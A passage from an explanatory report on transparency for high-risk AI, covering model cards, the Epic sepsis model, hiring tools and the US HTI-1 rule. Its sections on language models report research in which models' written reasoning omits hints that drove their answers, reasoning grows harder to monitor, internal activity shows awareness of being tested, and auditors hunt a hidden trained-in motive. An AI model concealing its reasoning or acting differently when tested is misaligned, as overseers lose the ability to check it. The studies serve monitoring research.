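A model card is a short standard document on a model's purpose, data, test results and limits. The instructions for use that Article 13 requires cover much of the same ground. American rules have required similar information about predictive tools in hospital software. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of the required items, including the tool's output, intended and out-of-scope uses, training and test data, developer and source of funding. A card for the X-ray reader might look like this, with invented figures:

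| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Flags possible fractures in X-rays of arms and legs, for a doctor to confirm |
| Out-of-scope uses | Skulls, ribs and spines; limbs in plaster |
| Output | A score from 0 to 1, with an alarm at 0.5 or above |
| Training data | 400,000 images from 12 hospitals |
| Test data | 6,000 images from two other hospitals, including 1,000 with a fracture |
| Overall results | Flagged 900 of 1,000 fractures (90%) and cleared 4,750 of 5,000 images without one (95%) |
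| Weakest group | Children under six: flagged 26 of 40 fractures (65%) |
| Maintenance | The provider repeats the test every year and tells hospitals before it changes the model |
| Developer and funding | The company that sells the system built it and paid for the tests |

A hospital could turn most of these entries into rules for its staff. It could tell them not to use the system on limbs in plaster, for example, and have a doctor read every X-ray of a child under six without relying on the system.

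The entry for young children is essential because their 40 fractures barely affect the overall figure of 90%. Without it, a children's hospital might expect the system to miss one fracture in ten, when it would miss about one in three among the youngest patients. The counts are also useful because they show how uncertain the 65% figure for young children is. With only 40 fractures, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%.

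### The same figures in two departments

Even a complete and correct card can mislead. The X-ray reader flags 90% of fractures, which is its sensitivity, and clears 95% of images without a fracture, which is its specificity. Suppose the hospital uses it in two places. In the emergency department, 20% of patients who have an X-ray turn out to have a fracture. In the arthritis clinic, where doctors take X-rays for other reasons, only 1% do. For 10,000 patients in each place, the results would be:

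| | Arthritis clinic | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fracture | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 1,800 |
| False alarms | 495 | 400 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 15% | 82% |
| Fractures among patients the system clears | 10 of 9,415 | 200 of 7,800 |

In general, if $s$ is the sensitivity, $c$ the specificity and $p$ the share of patients with a fracture, the share of alarms that are right is

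$$\frac{sp}{sp+(1-c)(1-p)}$$

So few clinic patients have fractures that even a 5% error rate among the rest produces far more false alarms than there are fractures. A doctor there should treat an alarm as a reason to look again, since about six in seven are false. In the emergency department, most alarms are right, but the doctor should be more careful when the system finds nothing, because about one in 39 of the patients it clears has a fracture, compared with about one in 940 in the clinic.

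The provider can't print the right figure for every department, because it doesn't know how common fractures are in each one. It could print the formula or a few worked examples, but a doctor on a night shift is unlikely to do the calculation. Somebody at the hospital would have to do it in advance and give each department its own instructions.

The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places. In practice they can vary a lot, as hospitals found with a widely used tool for predicting sepsis.

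### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill within days. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to know which patients are about to develop it. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Developers often summarise such a model's accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A model that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites.

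In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the Epic sepsis model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They found an AUROC of only 0.63. At their alert threshold, the model caught 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later test in two emergency departments in Houston, cites the 33% and 12% figures as a reason for testing the model in more hospitals.

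The Michigan result was not unusual. The meta-analysis found an average of 0.65 across three independent studies, with large differences between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for independent tests. The model therefore matched Epic's best figure for at least one group of patients and did no better than guessing for another. A hospital could not have predicted from Epic's figures which result it would get.

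Developers' figures are sometimes closer to what hospitals experience. Epic reported 0.73 at one site for its model that predicts hospital readmissions, and five independent studies averaged 0.70.

The sepsis model's use of antibiotic orders as an input may have been part of the trouble. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model's predictions may have reflected that suspicion. A hospital that knew the model's inputs could have spotted this risk before testing anything, which would have helped it judge whether the accuracy figures were relevant.

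Epic released a second version in 2022. The original was a form of logistic regression, although Epic kept it proprietary. The new version uses gradient-boosted trees, which are harder to read, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. The new version beat the original on every measure at every site.

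This time Epic's figures were about right. The company reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and the researchers found 0.82 to 0.92. The paper's source for Epic's figures is a video meeting with two people from the company, which suggests that Epic had not published them. The hospitals still had very different experiences:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
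| Patients who developed sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Base rates alone don't explain these differences. Sepsis was slightly more common among the Michigan patients than among those at Emory, so if the model worked equally well in both places, a higher share of its alarms would have been correct at Michigan. The share was about half as high as at Emory, because the model wrongly flagged 17% of Michigan patients without sepsis and only 6% of those at Emory. A larger share of Emory's cases began in the emergency department, and the researchers think the model is better at predicting infections that patients arrive with than those that develop in hospital.

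A more practical problem is that a card with one recommended alert threshold would have been wrong for at least some of these hospitals. If Epic's instructions had recommended an alert at 37, the right level for Emory, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

The share of correct alerts also depends on what counts as an alert. At Michigan, 13% of the patients the model ever flagged went on to develop sepsis. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and only about 2% of its high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours. A team drawing up a list of patients to watch needs the first figure, while a nurse deciding whether to leave another patient immediately needs the second, so a card that gives only one is likely to mislead somebody.

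Epic also warns that the scores are unreliable during a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count is available. The researchers followed its advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting those patients as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught from 60% to 42%. The warning belongs in a model card because a hospital can respond by doing blood tests sooner or by checking new arrivals without the model.

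By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the original, four years after the Michigan study. Publishing poor results evidently doesn't stop hospitals from using a model, though some may have tested it on their own patients and found that it worked.

### An American requirement comes and goes

Since January 2025, American hospitals have had a right to much of the information on such a card. ONC, the federal health-technology office, certifies electronic-records software, and more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to the law firm Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Developers who include a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, in certified software must give users 31 "source attributes" in plain language, on the screen or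 through a link. These attributes include who paid for the tool, its known risks, how the developer tested it and how well it performs. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

ONC proposed to abolish the requirement on 29 December 2025, when it had applied for less than a year. The California Department of Justice (2026) summarised and disputed ONC's reasons in a letter opposing the proposal:

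- Most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information, and ONC knew of no public evidence that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at it.
- The savings and other benefits that ONC expected had not appeared.
- Other technology companies working in healthcare did not have to meet the requirement, which made oversight inconsistent.
- Removing it would reduce developers' costs and encourage innovation.

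The lack of public evidence is a weak argument. Hospitals don't normally publish records of who opened which page in their software, and a year is a short time to study a new requirement. But California had no such records either. Its main evidence was an inquiry it began in 2022, in which many hospitals reported that they relied on suppliers' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased. They generally couldn't see how suppliers had built the models, and much of the important information was proprietary. The inquiry showed that hospitals lacked information, but not that the cards supplied it in a form they could use.

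California also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. People can value transparency without reading the documents meant to provide it, so the survey result doesn't refute ONC's complaint. California argued that if staff do find the cards hard to use, the government should improve them.

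The best answer to ONC is that the cards mainly serve a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. Some public comments made this point, and a large majority opposed the removal, according to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on the health blog Nonalgorithmic. A doctor doesn't need to open the X-ray reader's card if a safety team has read it and told staff not to rely on the system for children under six. Counting how many clinicians open the card would miss this benefit. But the argument assumes that such a team exists, which is less likely in a small hospital.

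ONC published its final rule in October 2026, removing 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed. It still abolished the source attributes, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's auditor.

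According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC again argued in the final rule that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that the costs discouraged investment. It also said that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination. Many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so only the discrimination rule would apply to them. The government expects the changes to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, so the cost of the cards can't be determined from it.

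Hospitals can still ask for the information. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and requiring a new set whenever the supplier updates the model. A large hospital group may be able to insist on this, but a rural hospital has less bargaining power and may not know what to ask for. Once Article 13 applies, deployers of the high-risk systems it covers won't have to ask for the information.

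There is little evidence on whether a good document changes what its readers do, and an experiment by He and colleagues that used analogies to explain accuracy was not encouraging. A safety team can partly make up for this by turning the figures into rules, so the doctor only has to remember the rules.

### The case at hand

A model card describes how a system performs on groups of patients, but a doctor has to decide about one patient. According to the invented card, the X-ray reader misses about 9% of fractures in patients aged six and over. When the system clears a 40-year-old's wrist, the doctor knows the result might be wrong but has no more reason to doubt it than the one before. A doctor who has only the card can either trust the system for everyone in that group or for no one.

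To choose which outputs to override, the doctor needs information about the particular image, which could come from the doctor's own reading or from a confidence score that is reliable for patients like this one. In the trial with AI-trained physicians, the traffic lights gave this kind of information about each ChatGPT recommendation.

A card can be more useful if it divides patients into smaller groups, but the groups soon have too few test cases. Suppose the provider wants separate results for five age groups, four makes of X-ray machine, ten parts of the limbs and two types of fracture. With 1,000 fractures in the test, the 400 combinations would have an average of 2.5 each, and some would have none. The provider could list the combinations it didn't test, but it can't list conditions it never thought of, such as unusually dark images from a portable machine that the hospital buys two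 years later.

Testers can also miss errors because of how they define the right answer. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a laboratory culture and given antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both overlooked a patient's sepsis, the study recorded no error. The alerts may also have affected the results, because a doctor who sees one may be more likely to order the culture and antibiotics that make the alert count as correct. The researchers think this effect was probably small, since recorded sepsis did not become more common after the hospitals introduced the new version.

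Some problems appear only when people use a system and record what happens. Medicare, the American health programme for older people, is testing AI-assisted approval of treatments in six states. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the reviewers approved more than half of the requests the AI had not approved. Some of those may have been difficult cases that the AI was right to leave to a person. But no document written before the trial could have included these figures, and the public learned of them only because officials kept records and a campaign group sued for them.

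## What changes when the system is a large language model or an agent?

The methods described so far mostly assume that a system takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number or a category. A language model that ranks job applications takes whatever the applicants wrote, and it can return a score, a paragraph of reasons or both. It will also explain itself in plain English when asked, even to an owner who has never heard of SHAP. That makes it easier to question than a scorecard or an X-ray network, but the same model generates the explanations, and they may be as wrong as the ranking.

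### Why the earlier methods fit poorly

SHAP divides a score among named inputs such as income and missed payments, but a CV has no such list. A provider could treat each word as an input, but "managed" means different things in "managed a team of twelve" and "managed to finish the course". When the output is a paragraph instead of a score, SHAP also has no number to divide. Counterfactuals are difficult too, because there are endless ways to rewrite a CV. The smallest change that moves an applicant up the ranking may be a synonym, and the owner learns nothing useful from that.

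Documentation is harder too. An X-ray reader does one job, so its provider can report how many fractures it misses. A language model can do thousands of jobs, and each new set of instructions (a prompt) in effect creates a new system to test. Test results for ranking nurses' CVs in English may not hold for lorry drivers' CVs in Polish. The same CV can also get a different score each time it is scored, because many language models choose their words partly at random.

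Changing the input and running the model again is one method that still works. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* suggests that providers use ablation tests, which remove one attribute from a CV and record how the score changes. Suppose a provider deletes the graduation year from 200 CVs and the older applicants' scores rise by six points on average. The provider has then found a fault without needing to know how the model works.

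### A supplier that can't see inside its own product

The company that sells the hiring tool often did not build the language model in it. The AI Act makes that company, as the tool's provider, responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, but the model's developer has much of the relevant information.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* explains that the model's developer must give the tool's provider only a high-level description of the model, its development and its data. Only national authorities and the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, get a fuller file, which includes the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices. Developers can also withhold trade secrets. A 2025 code of practice includes a standard form for documenting a model, but signing the code is voluntary and the form requires little more information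 than the Act does.

Article 25 is meant to fill the gap by requiring written agreements between the tool's provider and its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs. The AI Office may recommend standard terms but had not published any when the paper came out. Until it does, a small software company will have to negotiate its own terms with one of the world's largest AI developers.

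The provider could choose a model with openly available parameters, which it can test in more ways and protect from unannounced changes. Such a model is still a black box, and the paper cites evidence that closed models tend to perform better. The provider therefore faces a version of the choice between accuracy and interpretability, but must also weigh access to information. If it chooses a closed model, its instructions for use may omit facts that the provider never had.

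### Do a model's stated reasons match what drove its answer?

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, seems to provide a record of how the model reached its output, which the other methods lack. The reasons a user sees in the final answer are separate text that the model writes afterwards.

To test a model's stated reasons, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint almost certainly caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's text mentions it.

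Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran this test on two models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). When a hint changed a model's answer, the chain of thought mentioned the hint about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (2026) extended the test to 12 models with openly available parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate of mentioning the hint ranged from about 40% to 90%, so a deployer can't assume that a result for one model applies to another.

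The user may see a less complete account than the chain of thought contains. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword search that found acknowledgments of the hint in 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A keyword search is crude, since a model can mention a hint without saying that it mattered. Still, the gap is large, and many products show users only the final answer or a summary of the steps. In a hiring tool, the hint might be a famous university's name on a CV, and the owner could read a fluent paragraph about the candidate's experience that never mentions the university.

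Researchers can also test a chain of thought by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, then seeing whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't use the written steps to reach its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues in which models went on writing long after they had settled on an answer. It also cites two 2025 studies that found the text more faithful when a model needed to write out the steps to solve the problem. This kind of checking therefore suits a long calculation better than a judgement that one applicant seems stronger than another, which a model may be able to make without writing anything first.

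Models are also getting better at working without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two warning signs: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how far it can control what it writes in one. Better basic training and some design changes improved the first, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase the second. The researchers acknowledge that both signs are imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

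Current models fit that expectation. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning as harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Acknowledgement rates from 2025 may therefore be too high for the models a hiring tool would use now.

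A model's stated reasons can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations from the 18 models tested helped an observer predict how each model would answer related questions. A model's own explanations helped more than those other models wrote for it, though between 5% and 15% of the explanations were badly misleading. The observers were other language models, so the study shows that the explanations contained useful information, but not that a recruiter would be able to extract it.

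The two kinds of result are compatible. If a tool writes that it ranked an applicant low for lack of supervisory experience, the owner may correctly predict that it will rank other applicants without such experience low too. But the explanation can still omit that the tool ranked another applicant at the top because of their university.

### Tracing and translating a model's internal activity

Some researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a text and producing the next word, instead of relying on the model's account. One way to trace a computation is to break the activations into components that seem to stand for recognisable things, such as a city or a rhyme, and then map which components influence which.

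Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used this approach to study how a model added 36 and 59. Inside the model, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Tracing revealed this mismatch, which no one could have found by reading the explanation alone. But tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a specialist needed hours to analyse even a short one.

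A newer approach translates activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the original, the better the pair scores:

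$$\text{variance explained}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ is the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable, so in principle the two copies could develop a private code. The researchers discourage this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of text and then penalising the describer for drifting from that style.

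They also checked some descriptions against other evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned a user whose first language was Russian, which led the team to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another check, they changed a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the change back into numbers and added it to the model's activations. About half the time, the poem's ending then changed to match the edit.

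A model card is useful to deployers only if the system behaves in tests as it does in use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a safety test in which a Claude model could do damage while writing code. Descriptions of the model's internal activity referred to being tested in 16% of cases, though the model's written text never did. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. These figures don't show that the models behaved differently in tests, but they are a reason to compare test results with records from ordinary work.

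The descriptions can be wrong. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right even when such details are false, and that a claim is more reliable if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. A deployer can easily catch an invented quotation by checking the text, but has no original against which to check a statement about the model's reasoning.

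In a harder test, automated auditors had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them. That is a considerable improvement for a research tool, but a hospital or employer that relied on it to find such a fault would still miss it at least 85% of the time.

Few deployers could use these tools, because the tools require access to the model's activations. Someone who uses a closed model over the internet sees only its text. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes an earlier contest to find a model's hidden goal, in which the team with only this access failed. Anthropic has released its code and trained translators for several open models, so a bank with machine-learning staff could experiment with those. The amount of computation is another obstacle,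 since describing a single activation takes hundreds of words or word fragments and a long document contains thousands of activations.

Developers have lowered their ambitions for interpretability. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand fully how neural networks work, but this has proven difficult. The team now prioritises safety work that could produce benefits within about 18 months. Translating a model's internals into text is proving more tractable and is becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its own models, though the team doesn't consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced a similar move at Google DeepMind, from reverse-engineering networks to solving practical problems.

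Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that better interpretability would open up uses such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to explain decisions. That would also require testing interpretability tools with the people who would use them at work, which researchers have hardly begun to do. They have tested the tools with specialists and automated auditors, but published trials with loan officers, doctors or recruiters are hard to find. For now, a deployer is more likely to benefit indirectly, when a developer finds a fault and repairs or reports it.

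### How people respond to a language model's answers

Staff will mostly have only the model's text to go by. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues first watched people answer factual questions with a language model's help and noted which features of its responses influenced them. They then varied those features in a preregistered experiment with 308 participants. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

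Sources probably help because people can check them, which fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. A contradiction also helps because it warns the reader about a particular answer. But a developer might train a model to write more consistently without making it more accurate, and readers would then lose that warning.

The wording and length of a model's explanations also affect how much people trust its answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people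 became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

An earlier experiment with medical questions, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), similarly found that first-person expressions of doubt made people agree with the system less and answer more accurately. Providers can therefore help people rely on a model more appropriately through wording alone, provided the model's internal confidence predicts its errors well. The 2026 trial in which traffic lights helped physicians use ChatGPT supports this approach, because the lights also drew attention to doubtful cases.

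### Would a chat interface help the least expert users?

Unlike a printed manual, a chat interface can respond when the owner of a small firm asks what "threshold" means. It can define the term, use an example from the owner's own trade and answer a follow-up question. If the main difference between expert and inexpert deployers were that only experts could understand the documentation, chat interfaces would greatly reduce that difference.

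In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) compared a chat interface for explanations with a visual dashboard. People who used the chat understood the system better and trusted it more. But both groups over-relied on the system, and the over-reliance was worse when a language model powered the chat. The researchers suspect that easy access to explanations makes people overestimate how much they understand.

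People also have to know what to tell a chatbot. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who could use any other source they liked. Participants often left out important details and didn't always adopt the model's correct suggestions. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a doctor would still know more than a layperson about which details matter.

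Neither experiment compared experts with novices on a deployer's tasks, so we don't know whether chat narrows the gap between them. It probably narrows the gap in access to information more than the gap in ability to check it. Much also depends on where the chatbot gets its answers. If it finds and quotes the provider's tested error rate, the owner can verify that figure. But when it answers "Why did you rank her fourth?", it produces another explanation of its own, with the same weaknesses as the first and a more persuasive format.

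### The small firm's hiring tool

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* lists the stages of a typical hiring tool as extracting facts from the CV, converting them into numbers, scoring the candidate, producing a shortlist and leaving the final decision to a person. Older tools scored candidates by counting keywords that matched the job description. They missed synonyms, but a recruiter could see which words had counted. A language model can combine most of these stages into one step, which captures more of the text's meaning but leaves fewer intermediate results to inspect.

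Suppose the tool misreads a two-column CV and misses a forklift licence. If its written reason is "no forklift licence", the owner can open the CV, see the licence and correct the ranking. If the reason is "less suited to a fast-moving team", the owner has nothing to look up. A provider could therefore help by making the tool quote the passage behind each reason, much as sources helped Kim's participants. The owner could then confirm that the reason is true, but not that it determined the rank.

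The owner also has to check the CVs of rejected applicants. With 80 applicants and a shortlist of five, most owners will read only the explanations for the five people the tool favoured, but the lost licence will probably belong to one of the other 75. Reading ten of the rejected applications at random would give the owner a chance of noticing that the tool mishandles a certain layout, though it would not measure the error rate precisely.

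For providers, the paper offers a toolkit of 94 checklist items and 488 questions, developed with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. One question is what information and tools allow recruiters to interpret an output. Another is which failures in outside systems could cause errors, since a model's developer can change its behaviour with an update and so suddenly alter the ranking. Nobody has yet tested the toolkit with its intended users. A bank's compliance department could work through it, but the owner of a ten-person firm who has set up a chatbot to sift CVs is very unlikely to, even though setting it up may have made the owner a provider in law.

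### When the output is a chain of actions

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking a series of steps, often in other software, without asking for approval each time. In recruitment, it might screen CVs, rank the candidates, interview some by chat, book meetings in a calendar and email rejections to the rest. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Act never defines "agent", but that agents like this meet its definition of an AI system. An agent that does this work is high-risk under the Act for the same reason a ranking tool is.

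Interpreting an agent's output means following what it did and why one step led to the next. Small error rates add up over these steps. If each of ten steps goes right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, all ten go right only about 82% of the time ($0.98^{10}\approx0.82$). After a mistake at the start, every later step can still look sensible. If the agent fails to extract the applicant's forklift licence, it is reasonable, based on the information it has, to rank them low, leave them out of the interviews and send a rejection.

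An agent also changes when a recruiter can intervene. A recruiter can override a ranking before acting on it, but can't recall an email that a candidate has read. A full explanation the next morning would help with complaints and repairs, but it would come too late for the recruiter to prevent the harm, which overseers should be able to do under Article 14. One solution is to let the agent prepare everything but require approval before any step that can't be undone. The recruiter then faces a queue of drafts, each with a fluent justification, and may approve them as readily as people accept other outputs that come with explanations.

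A complete log would show each step, but for one vacancy it could run to hundreds of pages. If another model summarised it, the deployer would have to trust the summary. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. The institute warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that researchers poorly understand their limits, and that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops.

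An agent's actions are in one respect easier to interpret than its reasons, because a recruiter can check a calendar entry or a sent email without knowing anything about language models. A deployer could learn a good deal from a table of what the agent did to each applicant, and could compare rejection rates between groups without reading the agent's reasoning. The table wouldn't explain why the agent rejected someone, but it would help the deployer decide which decisions to investigate.

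There is little official guidance, and according to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office had published nothing specific to agents by early 2026. They advise providers to begin with a complete list of an agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This list would also be a good start for instructions for use, because it would show the owner what the agent can do, which a description of the underlying model would not.

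The hardest case Nannini and colleagues consider is an agent whose behaviour gradually changes in use, for example because it stores notes on past vacancies and consults them for new ones. The provider's tests cover the agent only as it was when tested. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how it has changed since then. A provider could avoid this by clearing the agent's memory after each vacancy or by recording every change and repeating the tests, but the product would be less adaptable.

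## Can the information be fitted to the system and to the deployer?

Article 13 lists what the instructions for use must cover but leaves providers some choice over the form and level of detail. Providers can therefore give the owner of a small firm different material from a bank's statisticians, and can document a scorecard differently from an agent. Researchers and regulators have proposed several ways to match the information to the system and its users. Some address complex models and others address users' limited skill, but few are supported by evidence from real deployers.

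### Explanation cards

The applicant with $4,000 in the bank had to guess what else would hold true once she had saved the $14,000 in her counterfactual explanation. Günther and colleagues want the provider to work this out in advance and attach an explanation card to the advice. For a counterfactual, the card covers three properties that people tend to take for granted:

- Monotonicity means that going further than the advice does no harm. If $14,000 is enough, so is $20,000.
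- Stability of the counterfactual means that the advice still works if other facts change within stated limits, for example if the applicant is 34 when she reapplies.
- Stability around the input means that the model also refuses similar applicants, who could succeed by making the same change.

Suppose model $f$ approves anyone who scores at least $t$. The applicant's data are $x_0$ and the counterfactual is $x_C$. The counterfactual is stable if $f(x)\ge t$ for every case $x$ in some box around $x_C$, such as a range of ages and balances. It is stable around the input if every case $x$ in some box around $x_0$ satisfies

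$$f(x)<t\le f\bigl(x+(x_C-x_0)\bigr)$$

This means that the model refuses $x$ as it stands but approves it after the suggested change.

A provider can read these boxes off a decision tree, because each endpoint of the tree covers a box of cases with the same output. Suppose the applicant's current data lead to an endpoint for people aged 30 to 40 with less than $5,000, and the counterfactual leads to an endpoint for people under 36 with more than $12,000, whatever their income. The bank can then tell her that the advice holds until she turns 36 and that a higher income would do no harm, so her plan to reapply at 34 is safe. It can also tell her that a little over $12,000 would be enough. To find out who else could use the same advice, the provider subtracts the suggested $10,000 from the second box's $12,000 threshold and looks for the overlap with the first box. The advice works for applicants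 aged 30 to 35 with between $2,000 and $5,000.

Günther and colleagues built a real card of this kind from German credit data. The model refuses an applicant who has no savings, and the card recommends saving 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this will work as long as the applicant has more than 100 marks and does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. Applicants under 26.5 years old with similar finances get the same refusal and advice.

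An ordinary counterfactual would not have warned the applicant about the checking account, which many people would open along with a savings account. But the card covers the remaining inputs with one general warning, so a 26-year-old still can't tell whether the advice will hold at 27.

Another card, for a model that predicts income, recommends a master's degree and longer working hours. The advice holds only if the person has no education beyond the master's. A deployer who read that a doctorate might invalidate the advice would have good reason to question the model.

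The cards move the work of interpretation from the user to the provider, who can run the model as often as needed and fill in a text template with the results. They also make the provider's claims easier to check. If a bank says its advice holds for everyone under 36, an inspector can run the model on a thousand applicants under 36.

A SHAP explanation needs a different card. In one example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. In a chart of many patients, the SHAP contribution of age rises as patients get older, so the doctor might expect the model to give a 43-year-old patient a higher risk at 53. But the contributions of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, and in one case the chart rises while the patient's predicted risk falls. The card therefore adds two lines to the chart, marking the largest and smallest changes in predicted risk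 when the provider varies only the age of similar patients. The doctor can use the chart to anticipate the model's predictions if the lines are close together, but should ignore it if they are far apart.

For some models and cases, the provider can't give a useful guarantee. A counterfactual may hold only within a tiny box, or the two lines may be so far apart that the chart is useless. The card then carries a warning, which prevents a false conclusion but leaves the output as hard to interpret as before. If most of a system's cards carried such warnings, the cards would do little to help the provider comply with Article 13.

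Cards therefore help more with complex models than with users' lack of skill, and even for complex models the evidence is mostly theoretical. Günther and colleagues prove that either kind of stability makes a counterfactual informative in their minimal sense, while monotonicity alone does not. They took the limits on their loan card from a decision tree, which a specialist could have read without the card. The boxes of a random forest are harder to find and may be much smaller. The SHAP card can be used more widely because the provider only has to run the model repeatedly.

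Günther and colleagues leave user testing to future work. They cite a 2024 study by VanNostrand and colleagues in which people found counterfactuals that covered a region easier to understand than those that covered a single point. That is encouraging, but people can understand an explanation and still follow a wrong output.

### Guidelines for each sector

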